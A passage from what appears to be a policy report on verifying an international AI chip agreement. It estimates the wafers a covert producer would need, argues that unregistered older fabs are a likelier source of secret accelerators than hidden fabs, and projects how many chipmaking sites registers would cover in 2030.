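If customers widely adopted Intel's EMIB packaging, TSMC could make the logic dies and Intel could package them. SemiAnalysis reported in July that Google's next TPU would use EMIB-T, a newer version. Intel's packaging sites are already on the register, so wide adoption would affect their importance more than the number of sites listed.

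Panel-level packaging could bring in new companies. To control the cost of very large packages, TSMC is developing CoPoS, which replaces the round interposer wafer with a rectangular panel. TSMC is working on packages of nine and 14 mask fields, up from five now. A package of 14 fields would be about 110 mm square, so a 300 mm wafer could hold at most three, while a panel 510 mm square could hold 16. Display makers have suitable buildings and experience with large sheets of glass, so some might enter. The broad definition suggested earlier, any plant able to join HBM to a logic die, would still cover their plants.

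Accelerators that keep their memory on the logic die, like Groq's first chip, need no HBM. The largest is the WSE-3 from Cerebras, an American designer. It occupies nearly a whole TSMC 5 nm wafer and holds 44 GB. In the earlier example, one wafer yields 14 to 24 B300s, which together hold about 4,000 to 6,900 GB of HBM. Matching that capacity with WSE-3s would take roughly 90 to 160 wafers. On-chip memory is much faster than HBM and suits some work very well. A large switch to such designs would make logic fabs more important to inspectors.

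Production could spread much further if accelerators were made on older processes, because many more companies can run them. Older processes also affect whether a state could make accelerators in secret.

### Covert fabs

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert fab cannot make frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex to keep secret, and they expect this to remain true for some years. They write that covert fabs will become feasible as the computing power needed to violate an agreement falls. They give no figures for either claim.

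A violator would need surprisingly few wafers. Suppose a secret line gets only 12 good dies from a wafer with room for 60, a yield of 20%. The table compares dies like the H100's with similarly sized dies like the older V100's, and ignores packaging losses.

| Computing power, in H100s | Wafers of H100-type dies | Wafers of V100-type dies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 833 | 6,667 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 667 |
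| 100 | 8 | 67 |

A line that finished 500 wafers a month could make the dies for 10,000 H100s in under two months. The main obstacle is therefore the complexity of manufacturing. Even eight wafers of H100-type dies need hundreds of process steps and the machines for each, including lithography machines that use either EUV or many repeated DUV exposures. Lowering the computing power threshold hardly reduces this minimum set of machines.

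The lower threshold matters because it makes older chips sufficient. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, it falls eightfold in about 1.9 years, and 10,000 V100s could then do what had taken 10,000 H100s. V100s are made on a 12 nm process, which needs no EUV. Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion is therefore plausible, and "the coming years" might be only two or three. The decline in computing needs could slow if a treaty also restricted AI research, and older chips would still need memory and fast connections between them.

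However, a state with a known 12 nm or 14 nm fab would not need to build a secret one. It could run the 667 wafers needed for a cluster equivalent to 1,000 H100s as 27 lots among its ordinary production. An unregistered car-chip fab is therefore a more likely source of secret accelerators than a hidden fab. The lighter requirements suggested earlier for older fabs should include occasional sampling for very large dies.

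Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that hidden data centres will become a problem before hidden fabs do, because fabs will remain larger and easier to find. This seems right, since they estimate that a site with the computing power of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, far too small for a fab. They also expect about a million existing chips to remain unaccounted for, and a violator could start with some of those. But these chips will wear out, while a secret source of new ones could supply many small sites for years.

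One proposal is to track chipmaking machines as well as chips. This should work well for EUV machines, which have one supplier. It would be harder for DUV machines, since factories already own thousands and companies resell used ones.

### How many sites in 2030

The estimates below are for the end of 2030 and assume that no existing campus closes. They use the registers' criteria, which cover logic at 5 nm or finer outside China and 7 nm or finer in China.

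- **Low:** Only the clearest existing sites count. Six new campuses open outside China: Taichung, Kumamoto, Taylor, Yongin, Micron's Singapore plant and Amkor's Arizona plant. In China, Hua Hong and CXMT's Shanghai stacking plant join the three sites that current production requires.
- **Middle:** About half the doubtful existing sites count. Rapidus, Terafab, SK hynix's Indiana plant and Micron's Idaho site also open and qualify. About half the remaining Chinese candidates prove to be real producers.
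- **High:** Every doubtful site counts, and seven more open outside China. These are TSMC's South Campus as a separate entry, a TSMC fab in Texas, Intel's delayed Ohio fab, Micron's New York fab, another TSMC packaging site and two panel-packaging plants run by display makers. China has all 18 current candidates and six new campuses.

TSMC is evaluating Texas but has not committed to it, according to 张. The extra packaging site is based on a rumour about Erlin, in central Taiwan, that 赵 relayed.

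| | December 2026 | 2030, low | 2030, middle | 2030, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing campuses outside China | 24 to 29 | 24 | 27 | 29 |
| New campuses outside China | – | 6 | 10 | 17 |
| Chinese campuses | 3 to 18 | 5 | 12 | 24 |
| **Total campuses** | 27 to 47 | 35 | 49 | 70 |
| Companies outside China | 7 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Countries outside China | 4 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

All six new campuses in the low case belong to companies already on the register. The middle case adds Rapidus and the owners of Terafab, and the high case adds two display makers.

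The low and high totals differ by 35 campuses, of which 19 are in China. Of those 19, 13 are existing or planned sites whose role is uncertain. Learning what those 13 sites make would narrow the range more than settling all the doubts about new plants outside China, which account for 11 campuses.
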